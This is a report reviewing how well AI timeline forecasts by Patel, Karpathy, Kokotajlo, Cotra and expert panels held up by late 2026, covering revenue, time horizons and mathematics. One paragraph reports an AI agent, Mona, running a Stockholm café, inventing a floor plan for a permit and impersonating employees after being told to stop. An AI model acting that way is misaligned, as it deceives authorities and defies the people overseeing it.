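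The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance scores 0.01, and one who gave it 10% scores 0.81. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a single one can't show whether the forecaster is any good.

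The table lists some of the best-known forecasts and how they stood in early December 2026. It includes people mentioned earlier in this report as well as Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start the company Safe Superintelligence.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem around 2054 | Happened in 2026 |
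| Anthropic | March 2025 | AI equal to Nobel laureates in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027 | True of mathematics, not of most disciplines |
| Douglas and Bricken | May 2025 | Reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026 | Probably wrong |
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds that AI can do a small business's taxes by 2028 | Open |
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds that AI learns on the job like a person by 2032 | Open |
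| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that work like employees in about a decade | Open |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years | Open |
| Patel | December 2025 | AI companies "probably" release something called continual learning in 2026 | Partly right |
| Patel | December 2025 | AI earns hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 | Close to coming true |
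| Cotra | January 2026 | A 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 | Too low |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence by 2030 | Open |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Even odds of full automation by 2040 | Open |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Over 50% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Open |

### Patel's predictions

Patel set a demanding test for the tax prediction in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. The AI has to do the job as well as a competent general manager could in a week. The work includes finding receipts on different websites, emailing people for missing invoices and sending the form to the tax authority. He compared AI's ability to use computers in 2025 with its ability to use language at the time of GPT-2, four years before GPT-4. He expected impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027, but no AI that could complete a project like this from start to finish.

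The test for the 2032 prediction is whether an AI video editor, after six months in the job, understands Patel's preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would. On November 24, 2026, Patel said that GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor. That fits the prediction but hardly confirms it, because someone who expected such an editor in 2029 would also have expected there to be none in 2026.

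The prediction about continual learning had the nearest deadline. In December 2025 Patel wrote that "Labs will probably release something next year which they call continual learning", and that it would count as real progress. Start-ups sold products under that name in 2026, Microsoft promised "continuous improvement", and Cursor retrained its model on users' reactions. Patel was right about the direction of progress but only partly right about who would make it, because "labs" meant the leading AI companies and the clearest progress came from Cursor, a smaller firm.

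Patel's revenue forecast fared worse. He expected AI models to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion a year by July 2026. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, put them on course for more than $200 billion by December. Patel expected this growth to take up to four or five years, and it may have taken one. It also came without the advance in continual learning that he had expected alongside it, so the models evidently didn't need that ability to earn a lot of money.

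On November 13, 2026, Patel moved his forecast for superintelligence to 2030 at the latest and said 2027 was plausible. He changed his mind because of three months of debates, AI's progress in mathematics, and records from inside AI companies, including METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

The 2025 forecasts may still prove more accurate than the revised one, but the old and new forecasts are hard to reconcile. AI that matches the best experts in every field by 2030 would presumably match the best video editors, who learn on the job, so the even-odds date of 2032 now looks too late by Patel's own reasoning. Patel gave no probability for 2030, so the new forecast will be harder to score than the old ones.

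### An agent that does the taxes

Anthropic researchers Douglas and Bricken expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. In Patel's account, a user could tell such an agent "Go do my taxes", and it would search the user's email, Amazon orders and Slack messages, ask people for invoices, decide which costs were business expenses, check the doubtful ones with the user and file the return.

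Patel bet against this for three reasons. An agent might have to work for two hours before getting a training signal on whether it had succeeded. Developers had large collections of text for pretraining but none of recorded computer use. Even ideas that look simple afterwards take a long time to get working; Patel counted two years between GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model.

On short tasks, these obstacles mattered less than Patel expected. OSWorld tests agents on 361 simple jobs, such as adding page numbers to a document. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025. The median forecaster in a survey had expected 60%, and the final score was about the level the benchmark's designers had measured for people.

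AI did worse on longer, messier tasks. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm that the company Andon Labs put an AI called Mona in charge of. Mona arranged electricity and broadband, hired two baristas and applied to the police for permission to put seats outside, but it made up the floor plan for the application. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and when told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

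An agent like this could probably gather most of the paperwork for a tax return, but it should not be trusted to file one. Although better models have come out since Wiblin wrote in July, Epoch AI's later tests found no model that met the standard for an employee. Douglas and Bricken will therefore probably miss their deadline, though perhaps not by much. Todd's rule of thumb is that things AI company leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months, up to three times as long as forecast. Applied to a 19-month forecast from May 2025, the rule gives a date between the end of 2026 and early 2030. Patel's date of 2028 is near the middle of that range.

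Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's official forecast, which the company gave to the US government in March 2025. Anthropic expected that by late 2026 or early 2027, AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology and engineering. By November 2026, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem and hundreds of other open problems in mathematics, but it had no comparable record in most other disciplines.

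### Karpathy's decade of agents

Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that people should expect a "decade of agents", not a single year of them. He said that agents "just don't work", that they had no functioning memory and that they couldn't reliably use a computer. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports that in November he was writing about 80% of his code by hand and leaving 20% to agents, and that in December those shares were reversed. He thought agents had crossed a "threshold of coherence" that month. The Decoder's later *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable"* (2026) reports that an agent had built him a video-analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, a job that would have taken a weekend three months earlier.

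The Decoder calls Karpathy's change of view a complete reversal. He reversed his view of programming agents, but his forecast was about agents that you would hire as an employee or intern. Willison (2025) pointed out at the time that this was Karpathy's own definition of an agent. In January 2026 Karpathy still compared the models to a "slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev". They built on wrong assumptions without checking them and didn't ask for clarification. A company might hire a junior developer like that, but would expect them to improve. The decade has nine years left, and the forecast could still be right for most jobs, even though Karpathy's description of programming agents was out of date within two months.

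### Sutskever, Erdil and Narayanan

Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years for a human-like learner runs from 2030 to 2045. No result in 2026 can count against it unless someone builds such a learner early. Patel's median of 2032 is near the early end of that range.

Erdil has moved more than the other long-term sceptics. In April 2025 he expected AI to do everything a remote worker can do around 2045. In the November 2026 debate hosted by Patel, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation. The time remaining in his forecast fell from about 20 years to about 14. His view may have shifted more than that, since "full automation" sounds broader than remote work and could include physical jobs. He was the most cautious forecaster in that debate, but he still gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

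Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still defended the view of AI as a normal technology, "unless and until there is some future discontinuity such as through recursive self-improvement". This condition is reasonable, but it excludes the event that Patel and Kokotajlo are predicting, so an explosive speedup in AI research would not prove Narayanan wrong. If no such speedup happens, that would fit the forecast of gradual change, but many other views also predicted it.

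### AI 2027 and its authors' dates

*AI 2027* included numerical predictions that its authors could later grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of real events with the scenario's. For example, the scenario had the leading company's value rising from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months instead of two, or a third of the predicted pace. But its revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

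Across all the numerical predictions for 2025, progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. New data had raised this estimate to about 75% by July 2026, and in August the authors put it at 70–90%. The scenario starts in April 2025 and has AI advancing from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this advance would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between August 2027 and the end of 2028.

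The score for 2025 depended on how the forecasters chose to combine their predictions. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gave 75% rather than 65%. The time horizon was even harder to score because the graph published in April 2025 contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on the published curve, which a strict scorer would use, and at 104% of the pace on the curve the forecasters' model implied.

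Their own forecasts moved to later dates in 2025, then to earlier ones. In a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay, Kokotajlo gave 2028 as his median for the intelligence explosion, a year later than it had been when he was writing *AI 2027*. The next table shows the dates that followed for a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

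| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the April change mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year. By August the group had a second method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred this method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. If AI now makes programmers twice as fast and an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast, the gain over their speed without AI has to grow from 1 to 19 times that speed. If the gain doubles every five months,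 this takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The medians don't show how unsure the forecasters were. In August Lifland gave a 10% chance to a date before June 2027 and another 10% to a date after October 2070, a range so wide that hardly any outcome could show the forecast was wrong.

METR's assessment of Anthropic then led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to all revise their forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on November 10, they all predicted that 2027 would bring a Superhuman AI Researcher, meaning an AI that a company would give up its entire human research staff to have. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, even the most aggressive of their model's forecasts had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress 1.7 times as fast by November, the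 speed-up they took METR's figures to imply. They calculated that *AI 2027* had put that speed-up five months later. The world was therefore ahead of the scenario on this measure, which drives its plot, but behind it on most others.

An outcome with a 4% chance should make forecasters doubt both their model and the measurement. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3x. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its own contribution would be about 1.24x, leaving much less to explain. Lifland and colleagues checked several simple extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, while their adjusted model gave a median of February 2027. Most of these methods use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than if the data came from separate companies.

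### Three forecasts of the time horizon

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast METR's 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra went higher because recent growth might have been faster.

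Opus 4.6 came out the next month with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. In March Cotra, who by then worked at METR, no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours.

METR's November results put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about 40 hours, or one working week. That is around the top of Cotra's January range, so the forecast was too low, though Cotra had given a result that high a one-in-five chance. The March guess may turn out too high. If a 40-hour horizon in September doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches 100 hours in late January 2027. A model newer than Astra could still get there by the end of December. METR has also changed its task suite, so any comparison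 is rough.

Greenblatt made a more cautious forecast in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), expecting horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years and to reach two working weeks around the start of 2028. At that rate, horizons would grow from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to about 11 hours by September 2026, just over a quarter of Astra's figure. At the recent pace, two working weeks would come about a year earlier than Greenblatt expected.

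In the same post, Greenblatt cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, because 2025 had not brought the jump he had thought possible. Growth in time horizons then sped up. Similarly, Wiblin published an explanation of why experts' timelines had lengthened just as they were shortening again. In both cases a few slow months moved the forecast the wrong way. A few fast months could do the same, so the revisions of November 2026 should be treated with some caution.

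The third forecast came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which regularly asks AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with very good records of predicting world events) the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April 20 to May 11. When the survey opened, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos.

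Experts gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Todd had forecast six hours by the end of 2026 and thought in October that this was on track. If that forecast holds, eight hours will probably come in 2027.

### Surveys and panels

The worst miss concerned mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI's system solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, 28 years earlier. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such results, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". On July 3, 2026, less than ten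 weeks before the Navier–Stokes announcement, Wiblin remarked that the renaissance in AI mathematics he had once expected hadn't arrived.

Long-range answers in these surveys are also sensitive to wording. In the 2023 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a 69-year gap can't reflect a considered view of the technology. Some respondents may have allowed for slow adoption, although the second question asked when automation would be possible, not when it would happen.

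The published medians also depend on the analysis. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts have to fit a curve to each set and then combine the curves. If a researcher answers 10% by 2030, 20% by 2040 and 30% by 2060, that person's median comes entirely from the analyst's extrapolation beyond those answers.

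LEAP's headline date for AGI needs similar care. The panel's AGI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. A footnote describes it differently, as AI that beats the best human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. The expert median is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047. But the experts' median assumes that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100, and the experts gave that only an 80% chance. Their overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%. On the same assumption, they gave a 75% chance by 2065, or 60% overall, so even odds fall somewhere in the late 2050s.

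Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* also misreported the panel's answers to a question about slow, moderate and rapid progress, which the institute corrected after commenters found the error. The question asked what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best description of events, but the report treated the answers as the chance of each scenario. These can differ a lot. Even a panelist who is certain that progress will fall exactly between slow and moderate should answer 50% for each.

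In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related technologies, 38 of which have been settled. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% to the results AI later achieved on four tests, while experts had given them 24.6%. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%.

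These forecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50–4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They did much better than members of the public, but as individuals they couldn't beat a rule that simply continued the current trend. Those who did well on the short-term questions had no consistent view of the long-term risks, so a good record on benchmarks may not make someone's date for superintelligence any more believable.

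### Were cautious forecasters right about usefulness?

Epoch AI's review partly tests Patel's remark that models were becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people with short timelines, but more useful only at the rate predicted by people with long ones. It covers 421 people who forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030.

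| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software fixes | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

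Forecasts of the test scores were fairly good, with the biggest miss on Cybench. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, even though the forecasters were more excited about AI than nearly anyone. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an out-of-date starting figure instead of the correct one, about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, which was still too low.

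So the first half of Patel's remark holds up well, but the second half doesn't if usefulness means what customers pay. Revenue exceeded forecasts again in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by December, and the companies passed that by July. *AI 2027* projected that its leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. People also used AI at work more than forecasters expected. Most forecasters expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%.

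Cautious forecasts were more accurate about whole jobs and the economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and there hasn't been one. The assistant that Douglas and Bricken predicted hasn't arrived, and no AI has replaced Patel's editor.

Two tests that Wiblin describes show how both kinds of forecast could be right. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, gives models clearly specified tasks from 44 professions. In September 2025, human graders preferred the best models' work to a professional's about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the professional's work to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, although these graders were AIs. AA-Briefcase gives models about a month of office work, with thousands of untidy files and people who want different things. Fable 5 led that test too, but met all of a task's requirements only about 3%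 of the time. Firms will pay a lot for a model that can do tasks like GDPval's, but they still need employees for work like AA-Briefcase's.

This division fits the evidence better than Patel's did. The cautious forecasters underestimated test scores and spending, and have been about right on AI replacing workers. But they made few numerical forecasts about messy work, so much of their success there comes from predicting that something wouldn't happen yet.

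### Why early scores favour fast forecasts

The milestones reached so far are a biased test of a long-range forecast, because any that come later than predicted won't be reached for years. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster lists 20 milestones, each with a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and a median date of 2035. About two will happen by the end of 2026, roughly nine years ahead of the median, and none can have come late by then. A review of only the milestones reached would make the forecaster look far too cautious, even though the forecasts were well calibrated.

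The survey answer of 2054 is this kind of forecast, and reviewers pick it out because the problem has already been solved. The 28-year miss is still striking, but the same survey included other milestones with distant dates that nobody can score yet. Questions with a fixed deadline, such as the revenue or the time horizon at the end of a given year, avoid this bias because they can be scored whether progress is slow or fast. Most people were too cautious on those questions too, so the bias exaggerates the pattern but doesn't create it. Forecasts with near deadlines can also prove too fast, as Douglas and Bricken's soon will.

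The evidence is also weaker than the number of questions makes it look, because FrontierMath, the Olympiad, the Millennium Prize problem and much of the growth in time horizons all reflect the success of reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. A forecaster's opinion of that one method could therefore determine whether they got all four right or wrong. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

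Todd reviewed his own forecasts along with other people's, and the *AI 2027* team graded its own. Both were open about their misses, but people whose forecasts failed badly have less reason to publish a review.

Even when a forecast question is settled, the outcome may be only weak evidence for one leading forecast over another. Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 at a bit over 50%, and Erdil puts it at about 20%. If it happens, someone who had trusted them equally should favor Kokotajlo's view by about 2.5 to 1. If it doesn't, they should favor Erdil's by only 1.6 to 1, because Kokotajlo also thought that outcome nearly as likely as not. Their predictions for 2027 are further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects smaller advances, such as robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
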